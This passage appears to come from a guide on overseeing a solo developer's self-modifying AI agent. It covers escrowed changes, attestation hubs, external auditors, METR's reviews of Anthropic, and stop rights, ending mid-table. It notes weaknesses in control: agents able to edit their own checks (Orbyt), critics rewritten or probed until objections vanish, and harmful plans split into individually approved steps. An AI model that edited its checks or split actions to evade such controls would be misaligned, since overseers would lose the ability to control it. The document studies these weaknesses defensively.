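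A little-noticed exception can reverse a default. Santos-Grueiro notes that pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, now waits a day before accepting a new release, but by default it accepts a newer one if no release is old enough. Users avoid this exception only by setting the delay explicitly. An escrow agreement that refuses lapsed changes "unless the developer urgently needs them" would have the same weakness.

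Refusing a disputed change that is already live has to mean undoing it. If the change was meant to repair something harmful, the developer should switch off the affected part of the agent until someone has ruled on the dispute.

### Restoring the last reviewed version

Sometimes the developer has a safe version ready and shouldn't have to wait 72 hours to use it. During the concert that crashed Zabriskie, for instance, the permit gate stood in the way of the repair. An escrow agreement should let the developer restore the last version the outside reviewer examined, immediately and without anyone's permission.

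The key holders can allow this by signing that version in advance. Drift shows that signatures that never expire are dangerous, so this one should expire as soon as the reviewer has examined a newer version. The server checks the fingerprint so the developer can't slip in extra edits. The holder automatically notifies the reviewer, who examines the restoration within the usual 72 hours.

A developer can abuse this exemption in the same way as Ouroboros's unreviewed rollbacks, by declaring an emergency to remove a new safety check. Limiting the exemption to the last reviewed version reduces this risk, because new checks also go to the outside reviewer and that version should include them. An exemption for any reviewed version would let the developer pick the one with the weakest critic. If the last reviewed version has a weaker critic than the current one, the agent should stay off until the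 reviewer has looked at it.

The exemption should cover the whole snapshot, including the memory, because restoring the code alone may not restore the agent's behaviour. Restoring old memory can lose important recent information, such as a request not to contact someone, so the developer should save the newer notes first and use a reviewed change to add back any that are needed.

Package managers show why exemptions should be narrow. An optional pnpm policy rejects a release with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier releases had. Santos-Grueiro found that the policy blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because of a single genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. In response, 994 public projects exempted that fix.

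An escrow agreement can exempt one exact version, identified by its fingerprint, without letting in any other. A broader exemption would be riskier. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that compares each release only with others in the same series, so that fixes to old series can pass. The rule would have admitted genuine fixes, but also a malicious release of the popular package axios that an attacker published in an older series in March 2026.

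The holder should count how often the developer uses the exemption. One restoration in a year is unremarkable, but three in the weeks after a new check went live would need an explanation.

### Separate authorities for irreversible actions

Escrow review concerns changes to an agent, but a related proposal would restrict what the agent can do. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) notes that institutions don't supervise a doctor's reasoning, but they do require a valid licence, a patient record and a check for dangerous interactions, each from a separate source, before the doctor can prescribe a controlled drug. Salfeld-Nebgen proposes the same kind of requirements for irreversible actions by AI agents. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines irreversible actions as those whose effects the system can't reverse by itself, such as sending an email or posting in a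 public channel.

The agent can plan as it likes but has no power to carry out such an action. It has to collect attestations, which are signed statements that others can check for themselves. The process has four steps:

1. The agent tells a central hub what it wants to do. The hub replies with a random identifier for the request and a list of the attestations it needs.
2. The agent asks separate services to check one fact each. Each service signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse the answer for another action or save it for later.
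3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule. If any attestation is missing or out of date, it refuses.
4. If the request passes, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision in a hash chain.

In Salfeld-Nebgen's software example, an agent tries to release a new version of a product. Before the release, a testing service has to confirm that all tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code. A review service has to confirm two approvals and no unresolved comments, and a security scanner has to find no serious vulnerabilities.

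Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype but no trial of how well it prevents harm. The paper describes several limits of the design. A signature proves only that a service made a statement, which may be false. An organisation also has to decide which actions count as high-risk and write a correct rule for each. And the hub wouldn't stop an agent that split a harmful plan into steps that each looked legitimate. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) gives an example in which opening a firewall, widening an account's permissions, restoring an old service and exporting logs are each approved but together do serious damage.

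For a lone developer, the main difficulty is that the authorities may not be separate. The developer could run the tests, own the account that approves the code and configure the scanner. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) offers a useful measure, which is how many attestations a given number of controlling parties could alter. A single party can alter only one of three attestations from unrelated organisations, but a developer who controls all three services can alter all of them, so together they are no better evidence than the developer's own word.

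The two proposals could work together. If the agent wants to email a stranger, the holder could provide one attestation, confirming that the version making the request has no disputed changes awaiting a ruling.

### What escrow cannot do

Someone who can't read code can still keep escrow deposits safe and apply a deadline, but they would be guessing if they reviewed a change, and escrow doesn't fix that. Their signature on a review may even do harm, because it gives users the impression that someone has checked the change.

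Escrow also can't preserve an objection that nobody recorded. A developer could run the critic privately, revise the change until it passes, and then submit it with recording switched on. Some of those private runs will be ordinary drafting, but others could be attempts to find wording that the critic doesn't object to. If the developer has weakened the critic, the log may also contain no objections. If the developer deposited a fingerprint of every change, including those that drew no objection, the escrow holder could at least compare the changes that went live with the reviews on record.

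Finally, a developer can copy the agent to another computer, remove the lock and run it there. The holders' keys have no effect on that copy. The holders could control something the copy needs, such as the account from which it sends email, but the developer can usually open another account. Users who want the reviewed agent can check for the holders' signatures and refuse any copy without them, but this doesn't protect a stranger who receives an email from the unreviewed copy.

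## Choosing, paying and testing an external auditor

An escrow holder can show that nobody altered the record of an objection, but not that the developer ruled on it correctly. Under the rule for sending out risky changes, nobody but the developer looks at 32 of the 40 objections overruled in the invented month. An external auditor is an independent person or body that examines the system and past rulings and reports on them, but may not be able to stop anything. An audit is worth having only if the auditor can find faults and has little reason to overlook them.

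### Five threats to independence

The international code of ethics for accountants lists five threats to an auditor's judgement. Self-interest means the auditor gains from a particular result. Self-review means they are judging their own earlier work. Advocacy means they have already taken a side in public. Familiarity means they are too close to the client to be sceptical, and intimidation means they fear what the client might do. The table applies these threats to four people a lone developer might ask to do the audit.

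| Threat | Friend | Paid consultant | Funder | Rival developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Small, unless they use the agent | Wants to be hired again | Loses money if the project fails | Gains if the project fails |
| Self-review | May have advised on the design | May have helped to build the critic | May have approved the plan | May have written code the agent uses |
| Advocacy | May have recommended the agent | May advertise the project as a success | May have praised it to other investors | May have argued for a competing design |
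| Familiarity | High | Grows with each audit | Moderate, after regular meetings | Often low, but the field is small |
| Intimidation | Could lose the friendship | Could lose the contract | Low, because the developer needs the money | Could face a harsh audit in return |

Everyone in the table faces at least one of the five threats, but the threats don't all bias an auditor in the same way. A rival is unlikely to go easy on the developer but may exaggerate small faults or copy good ideas. A funder who hasn't yet invested has a strong reason to look for problems, while one who has invested may not want other investors to hear about them.

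The choice of auditor also depends on the task. A friend of the developer can safely count how many planted faults a critic catches, because goodwill is unlikely to change the count. Goodwill is much more likely to affect a judgment about whether an overruled objection was sound. The outsider who rules on the eight riskiest objections each month shouldn't audit those eight rulings, but could audit the other 32.

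### The Gujarat experiment

In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, auditors were more likely to approve a company's accounts if they imagined that the company had hired them. The best evidence from real audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed how factories there got their auditors, then measured both the audits and the pollution.

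Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The scheme already had safeguards, including certification that auditors had to renew every two years, a limit of three consecutive years with one factory, and a ban for filing false reports.

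Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
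2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

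| Result | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just within the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | About 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles. In the rechecks, 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

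Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories also raised the average under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

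Because the experiment introduced all four parts together, it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked also reported more accurately at factories under the old system, presumably because they realised that someone might check those reports too.

### What a lone developer could copy

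A developer can copy most of these features. They could name four competent people and have the escrow holder pick one at random. The developer would pay the full fee to the holder before the draw, and the auditor would receive it regardless of the findings. To copy the rechecks, the holder could send a fifth of the auditor's judgements to someone else on the list without telling the auditor which ones.

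Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to copy. An engineering college can check an auditor's smoke reading by measuring again, but two competent people may disagree about whether an objection was sound, as the reviewers of the Korean hospital alerts often did. A bonus would work better for planted faults, because whoever planted them knows the right answers.

Several developers could also set up a common fund and audit one another's projects. They should assign the audits by lot and not let any two developers audit each other, because both would then have a reason to be lenient.

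Copying only one feature may achieve little. Duflo and colleagues point out that rechecks are weaker if the client still chooses the auditor, because auditors known for leniency will still get work. A flat fee also fails if it doesn't cover the cost of the audit.

The Gujarat regulator could fine factories, close them or cut off their electricity, and often did. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the factories had lost a utility connection at least once. A lone developer's auditor usually has no such authority behind them. At the least, the report should go to someone other than the developer, such as the agent's users, on a date set before the audit begins. Otherwise the developer can withhold an unwelcome report.

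### METR's assessments of Anthropic

AI companies have recently given outside evaluators more access. The most closely watched case involves Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. Anthropic uses its models to help develop their successors and publishes reports on the risks, so it judges its own work much as a lone developer does, but on a much larger scale.

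METR has been willing to criticise these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating research. One problem was a staff survey whose sample size and framing made it weak evidence.

The terms of these reviews have changed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal report for August. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither.

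In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company would no longer be able to veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

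On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

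Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

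The access was most clearly useful for the August report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the report's public and private versions. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

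The public wording was literally consistent with 1.97 but understated the acceleration, and someone who had only the public report couldn't have known that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

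### How independent METR is

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't do the job because it has too few staff and its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that METR shares a research centre with some of those staff. He thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

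Money is less of a problem. METR relies mainly on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing credits from the companies it assesses. METR may also end up reviewing its own work, because many developers have based their safety policies on an approach it helped design.

SE Gyges is right about familiarity and about the limits of METR's authority. But he wrote in September, before METR published its November findings, which contradicted Anthropic on a sensitive point. An auditor that isn't fully independent can evidently still find things that a company's own report leaves out. It is much harder to know how often such an auditor overlooks things, especially when readers can't see the evidence.

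Brinsa adds that METR relied on documents and conversations with staff. Its evaluators never tried out the unreleased models and hadn't asked to, and Anthropic could turn down any particular request. Anthropic therefore controlled much of the evidence, though the evaluators decided what to conclude from it. A lone developer who hires an auditor should agree in writing that the auditor decides what the report concludes and that the report will list everything the developer withheld.

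### What reaches small developers

In early 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI assurance levels" for audits of leading AI companies. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Levels like these help because readers can't tell from the word "audited" alone whether someone spent an afternoon reading a summary or three months examining the system.

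The METR assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's work, which no hobbyist is likely to get. But a small project can use the idea of stating how deep an audit went. These four simpler grades would suit an agent with one developer:

| Grade | What the auditor examines | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | The developer's own summary | The reasoning is sound if the facts are right |
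| 2. Records | The full log and a random sample of rulings | The developer ruled reasonably on recorded objections |
| 3. System | An isolated copy of the agent, with planted faults | The critic catches faults like those planted |
| 4. Continuing access | Live records and unannounced tests | The findings still hold between audits |

A review at the first grade can still be useful, as METR's criticism of the February survey showed, but it can't reveal differences between the private and public figures.

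The cost is mainly the auditor's time. Re-judging 30 rulings at an hour each and spending a day on planted faults takes about 38 hours. If a developer paid for only five, the auditor can't have done all the work the certificate covers. In Gujarat, too, a price below the cost of taking the measurements was a sign that the reports were unreliable. Anyone relying on a certificate should ask how many hours the auditor spent, what they had access to and which faults they found.

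### Orbyt Labs and the checks its agents could edit

Justin Bartak runs Orbyt Labs, which makes job-search and salary-data products. He is the only human there, working with AI agents in twelve "officer" roles. On a page dated August 2026, Orbyt describes automatic checks that block even Bartak's own change when he is wrong, with "no flag to wave it through".

The company has some good habits. According to Orbyt, nobody trusts a check until they have seen it fail, and every detector comes with a harmless case it must not flag. Agents can suggest lasting lessons for themselves, but a lesson becomes permanent only with a human's signed approval, and none had received it by August. The company also gets a second opinion on large plans from another developer's model.

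Bartak's claim that the checks can block him may be true, but it answers only one of the six questions for tracing an objection. Orbyt's checks cover 83 kinds of failure, most of which lead only to a report. Bartak decides which failures can block a change, so he can weaken a check even if he has no way to skip it.

In November, Bartak (2026) wrote in *The Blueprint for the 100x Developer* that an outside review had found his agents could edit the checks that judged them. That doesn't mean any agent did so. He also described a constrained audit procedure and the decisions it leaves to him.

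All of this comes from Bartak, who has products to sell, but he had little reason to invent a finding that undermined his earlier description. The company had an internal auditor, an agent called the Inspector General. By its own account, it had been switched off since 20 July and was to stay off until a promotion script allowed it to run. According to another agent's briefing, which the company published in August, Bartak had found the two worst defects in its history before the agents did.

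An auditor can test for this weakness by asking the agent, on an isolated copy, to loosen one of its own checks and seeing whether anything prevents it. They should then try the same change from the developer's account, since the developer has more access than the agent and may have more reason to use it.

### Planting faults

The auditor plants faults to test whether the critic notices problems, and then whether the developer listens. The auditor writes harmful changes of the kinds that matter most, such as removing a spending limit or letting the agent email strangers, and mixes them with harmless ones. Without the harmless changes, a critic that objected to everything would get a perfect score. The escrow holder keeps the list of which changes are harmful sealed until the test ends.

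The first part of the test runs on an isolated copy and counts how many faults the AI objects to. In the second part, the developer rules on the objections as usual, without knowing which changes the auditor planted. As in Gujarat, the developer can know that checks happen but not when. The server must block the installation of every planted change, even if the developer approves it.

The faults a critic catches should be counted separately from the faults the system stops. If the critic catches 18 of 20 faults but the developer overrules 12 of those objections, the system stops only six.

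Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a critic that misses 14% of such faults would still catch all 20 about one time in twenty. The faults may also be easier to catch than real ones, particularly if the auditor invents them quickly. Old changes that passed every check and later caused trouble make better test material, as long as the agent has no memory of them.

### Judging past rulings again

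The auditor takes a random sample of past cases and decides each one again without seeing the original ruling, because planted faults can't show how the developer ruled on real objections.

In three months like the invented month, 96 overruled objections stay with the developer, at 32 a month, and the developer upholds another 30. The auditor could draw 20 of the overruled objections and 10 of the upheld ones, then shuffle them to avoid guessing how the developer ruled. The auditor should make the selection, from a log that the escrow holder has checked for deletions.

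Each case should include the objection, the exact change and the evidence available at the time, but nothing about what happened later. Knowing that a change went wrong would make almost any objection to it look wise.

Suppose that the developer wrongly overruled 10 of the 96. The probability that a random sample of 20 misses all ten is

(76/96) × (75/95) × (74/94) × … × (67/87) ≈ 0.085

Each fraction is the chance that the next of the ten wrong rulings falls outside the sample, given that the earlier ones did. So the sample contains at least one wrong ruling about 91.5% of the time.

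| Overruled objections reviewed | Chance of including a wrong ruling if 10 of 96 are wrong | Chance if 3 of 96 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.6% | 28.4% |
| 20 | 91.5% | 50.8% |
| 30 | 98.1% | 68.0% |

A sample of 20 will usually reveal a common problem but will probably miss a rare one. That is acceptable here only because the riskiest objections already go to an outsider individually.

The auditor also has to recognise wrong rulings. If they recognise only half of the ones they see, the chance of finding at least one of the ten drops from 91.5% to 67.5%. An auditor who knows little about the agent could easily do worse, so a second person should judge some of the same cases.

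Even if the auditor makes no mistakes, finding no wrong rulings in a sample of 20 is compatible with as many as 11 among all 96, by the usual 95% standard. The report should state that limit alongside the result. If the auditor does find a wrong ruling, they should check every other ruling on the same kind of objection, since the developer may have repeated the mistake.

### Following what happened next

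The third test uses events that the auditor had no part in judging. For every change the developer made despite the AI system's objection, the auditor records whether the developer later undid or repaired it and whether anyone complained about it. The auditor compares these outcomes with those of changes that drew no objection.

Suppose that in the same invented quarter, 450 changes drew no objection and 18 of them, or 4%, needed a repair within 30 days. If the critic's overruled objections had no value, about four of the 96 disputed changes would also need a repair. Twelve repairs among those 96 would be very unlikely by chance and would suggest that the critic had identified some real problems.

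If 12 of the 96 changes the developer made over the critic's objections later needed repair, that wouldn't show that the developer should have upheld all 96 objections, because the other 84 changes needed no repair. For each of the 12, the auditor would have to check whether the critic had objected to the fault that later appeared. If the critic had objected only to the cost of a change, and the change then broke something else, the breakage wouldn't make that objection sound.

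This test misses any harm that nobody noticed. The developer also decides what to repair, so a careless developer could have an excellent record. The test also can't cover upheld objections, because those changes never went live. The auditor should use the test alongside the blind re-judging, and look at the outcomes only after the re-judging is done.

### When an audit expires

A self-modifying agent may change before the auditor finishes writing, whereas an audit of an ordinary product can stay useful until the next version. The METR review published on 5 November covered models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. In that time, Hope, the long-running copy of Ouroboros, would make about 760 commits to itself at its average rate.

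Most commits don't affect what the auditor tested, and if every commit cancelled the audit, it would never be valid for a full day. Findings also go out of date at different speeds. A finding that the developer wrongly overruled two objections in May remains true about May, but a finding that the critic catches 18 of 20 planted faults is out of date as soon as someone changes the critic.

| What changes | What the auditor should repeat |
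|---|---|
| The critic's model, instructions, thresholds or reading material | The planted faults |
| The model that runs the agent, including an update by its supplier | The planted faults and the behavioural tests |
| The agent gains a tool or account that can affect strangers | The planted faults, with new ones that use the tool |
| Someone gains the power to overrule objections or edit the record | The six questions about each kind of objection |
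| The agent's behaviour drifts beyond a limit set in the audit | The whole audit |
| A change causes serious harm after the developer overruled an objection to it | Past rulings on similar objections |
| Three months pass without any of these | The whole audit |

In the invented month, three of the overruled objections concerned changes to the critic. The developer couldn't afford three full audits a month, but rerunning a stored set of planted faults might take an hour. The auditor should replace some of the faults each time, so the developer can't adjust the critic to pass that set.

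The developer may not notice every trigger, especially when a supplier updates a model without changing its name. The audit report can help by including a fingerprint of the critic's files, the exact model versions where the supplier provides them, and an expiry date. Anyone with access to the current files can check whether the critic is still the one the auditor tested. Fingerprints won't catch a gradual change in the agent's memory, so the auditor should also receive the results of the monthly behavioural tests.

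## Giving someone else the power to stop the developer

Even if a careful audit finds that the developer was wrong to overrule an objection, the developer can disagree and leave the change in place.

A stop right is an outsider's enforceable power to halt the system or block a change. Advisers, who give an opinion before the developer rules, and auditors, who report on the ruling afterwards, don't have this power. Either may persuade the developer, and a critical report may drive users away, but the developer remains the sole arbiter because neither outsider can reverse the ruling.

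Suppose the critic in the invented month objects to a change that lets the agent email strangers, and the developer overrules it. An adviser who agrees with the critic can only argue against the change. An auditor can tell the agent's users next month, after the emails have arrived. The holder of a stop right can block the change. Which kind of outsider a project has depends on what happens when the outsider rejects a change the developer wants.

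The holder of a stop right, like the holder of a release key, needs only the power to refuse. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) describes start-up investors with this kind of power, whose contracts may let them veto a sale of the company but not start one. Investors who want to replace the chief executive need a majority on the board.

### What start-ups show about founder control

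Many start-up founders begin with nobody above them, then give up some control to attract money and experienced staff. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, used surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups to see how giving up control affected the companies' value. Each company scored one point for founder control if a founder was still chief executive, and another if founders and other insiders held more than half the seats on the board.

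Each extra point went with a lower company value, based on the share price at the latest round of investment. Wasserman reports a fall of 17.1% when following the same companies over time and 22.0% when using all the responses. These figures are slightly too high, because the underlying differences of −0.158 and −0.199 in the natural logarithm of value correspond to falls of about 14.6% (1 − e^−0.158 = 0.146) and 18.0%. In companies two years old or younger, founder control made no significant difference to value.

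However, a founder whose product isn't selling may keep control because no investor wants a board seat, in which case the company's low value explains the founder's control. Wasserman reduced this problem by comparing each company with itself at different times, which was possible for the 49% that answered more than once. This removes the influence of anything constant, such as the quality of the original idea, but not of changes such as a sudden rise in sales, which could raise a company's value and attract investors who demand control. Wasserman accepts that the causation could run in either direction.

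Ewens and Malenko followed the boards of 7,780 American start-ups. At the first round of investment, founders and other executives most often controlled the board (47% of companies). By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of boards. In between, many companies had a period when neither side had a majority and an independent director could break ties. The typical board after the second round had two executives, two investors and one independent director.

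These independent directors seem to serve partly to settle disputes. Ewens and Malenko point out that a company wanting only advice could set up an advisory board or invite observers to its meetings, without giving anyone a vote. They also found that a tie-breaking director was 19% more likely when the first investors included a firm with a record of replacing chief executives.

A lone developer could use the same arrangement for disputed changes, with an outsider breaking the tie when the critic objects and the developer disagrees. But a start-up's independent director protects founders and investors from each other, and the people the product might harm have no seat on the board. Investors may also influence who becomes the independent director, and a developer would be similarly tempted to choose a friendly tie-breaker.

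Founders share control mainly because they need money, and they may now need less of it. When Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, start-ups in some industries no longer had to buy expensive hardware. Ewens and Malenko found that investors then became less likely to control the boards of companies in those industries. AI coding tools could have a similar effect if founders need to hire fewer people.

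More people are founding companies alone. Carta, which sells software for managing company shares, found in its *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026) that about 36% of the start-ups founded on its platform in 2025 had a solo founder, up from 31% in 2024. Its *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025) put the share at 23.7% in 2019. CTech reported a lower figure from another company, altshare, which found that nearly a quarter of new start-ups had a solo founder, almost double the share four years earlier.

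These counts leave out people who run an agent at home without forming a company, and they include solo founders who have appointed a board that can overrule them. So they show that more people are starting companies alone, but not how many have the last word on their AI system's objections.

### The case for one decider

The best evidence in favour of solo founders comes from Greenberg and Mollick's *Sole Survivors* (2020). They surveyed people who had raised money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and formed a company or other formal organisation. Their main analysis covered 3,526 ventures and allowed for differences such as the founders' experience and the amount they had raised.

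Compared with teams of three or more, solo founders had 2.6 times the odds of still running a for-profit business. Their odds of having closed or suspended the venture were 54% lower. They also earned more revenue than pairs of founders, and about as much as larger teams. (NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes solo founders as earning more than teams in general, which goes further than the paper.)

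Greenberg and Mollick suggest that solo founders avoid the delays of disagreeing with a partner. They also warn that people choose whether to found alone, so solo founders may differ in ability or ambition from those with partners. Everyone in the sample had already raised money, and only 12% of the people contacted completed the survey. Survival is also an ambiguous measure of success, because a solo founder can keep a poor business going for years with no partner to insist on closing it.

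There is other evidence against taking control away from founders. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* describes research by Danny Kim suggesting that investors may be wrong to push founders out. Some founders keep most of the votes after selling shares to the public by giving themselves a special class of share. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter in which technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. That gap may exist because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes.

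A single decider is also fast, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible. When two people share a decision, each may assume that the other has checked it. These are good reasons not to give an outsider a veto over every change, but they are less persuasive for the eight riskiest disputes in the invented month. Suppose half of those changes are harmful and the outsider judges three in four correctly. The outsider then stops three harmful changes and blocks one useful change. The veto is worthwhile unless a useful change does more than three times as much good as a harmful one does damage.

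Clear responsibility helps only if someone can act on it, because people can know who approved a change and still be unable to prevent the next one.

None of these studies measures harm to outsiders. A company's value, survival and revenue mostly reflect how well it serves its owners and customers. An agent that publishes false accusations about strangers could be cheap to run and last for years. Even a highly valued company can seriously harm its customers. Investors valued the cryptocurrency exchange FTX at $32 billion in January 2022, and it filed for bankruptcy that November with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing.

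### FTX and the missing controls

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX and owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm that did business on the exchange. After FTX collapsed, the bankruptcy specialist John Ray took over. Ray had managed Enron after accounting fraud brought the energy company down, but he told the court he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. Many companies in the FTX group had never held a board meeting. Employees requested payments in an online chat, and supervisors approved them with emoji.

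One detail in Ray's filing closely resembles a developer switching off a critic. FTX had software that automatically closed a customer's trades when the customer could no longer cover the losses. But the people in charge could turn this check off, and Alameda, a firm in which their leader had a large stake, had a secret exemption.

FTX had outside auditors and investors who had put in nearly $2 billion, but none of the main investors sat on its board. A later report by Ray described a lawyer who lost their job after raising concerns about Alameda's controls. People could object or ask questions, but nobody independent of Bankman-Fried was in a position to refuse.

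A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, so his is an extreme case and a poor guide to how honest founders behave. A dishonest owner might have deceived an independent board, and an outsider with the power to block Alameda's exemption would first have had to know about it.

### OpenAI and the board that reversed itself

Unlike FTX, OpenAI answered to the board of a non-profit, which could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but it gave the public few details.

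Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, the company's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, had offered them jobs. Many employees expected to profit from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis put at risk. By 22 November Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

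The reversal doesn't show whether the directors were right. A law firm later concluded that they had removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, and that this was within their powers, but that his conduct hadn't required it. It also found that concerns about product safety hadn't driven the decision. OpenAI chose and paid the firm, but a public summary of its findings is still better evidence than the number of signatures on a letter.

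The directors could legally remove Altman, but they couldn't make the staff stay. If employees had left as they threatened to, the directors would have been in charge of a company with few people in it. The directors also explained so little that it was hard for anyone else to take their side. And because they had used one of their most drastic powers, they were likely to back down once the consequences became clear. A power to block a single decision would have been less disruptive to use and easier to defend.

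Someone without a vote has even less influence. In May 2024 Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's safety work, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as TIME reported. Resigning is about the strongest pressure an adviser can apply, but an adviser who has resigned can no longer advise the company.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has tried to divide control in a different way. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects and can remove a majority of the board, but its single special share gives it no vote on other matters put to shareholders generally.

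The seven co-founders will control another single share through a jointly owned company. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg explains that if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

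According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust was originally to elect one of five directors, then two, then three. It also received advance notice of certain important board decisions. A lone developer should give the same notice to whoever holds a veto, because a veto is of little use if its holder learns of a decision only afterwards.

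A trust that holds a majority of board seats may still lack a majority of votes. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had four of the board's seven seats shortly before the filing, but one of those four was vacant. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had announced that directors chosen by the trust made up a majority.

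The trust's special share also doesn't let it block a new model or a disputed change directly. The trust has to choose directors who are willing to act, and those directors then have to vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members have experience in global health, national security, economics and physics, so they may need technical advice from people who don't work for Anthropic.

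It is hard to say how much protection this provides, partly because, as loops notes, the agreement that governs the trust isn't public. The arrangement does give people without a financial stake more power than anyone independent had at FTX. But if Anthropic's directors removed a popular chief executive, they could face the same pressure that OpenAI's did. Amazon and Google could add to that pressure because, although their shares normally have no votes, they supply computing power that the company needs.

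### Four stop rights for a small project

A developer working alone doesn't need five classes of share. The table gives four simpler arrangements, apart from the escrow keys described earlier.

| Stop right | Who holds the switch | What triggers it | What it costs | How the holder's interest can distort its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-maintainer's block | A second developer | A change on an agreed list | About a day of the holder's time each month | A friend may avoid conflict; an ambitious colleague may block changes to get their own ideas adopted |
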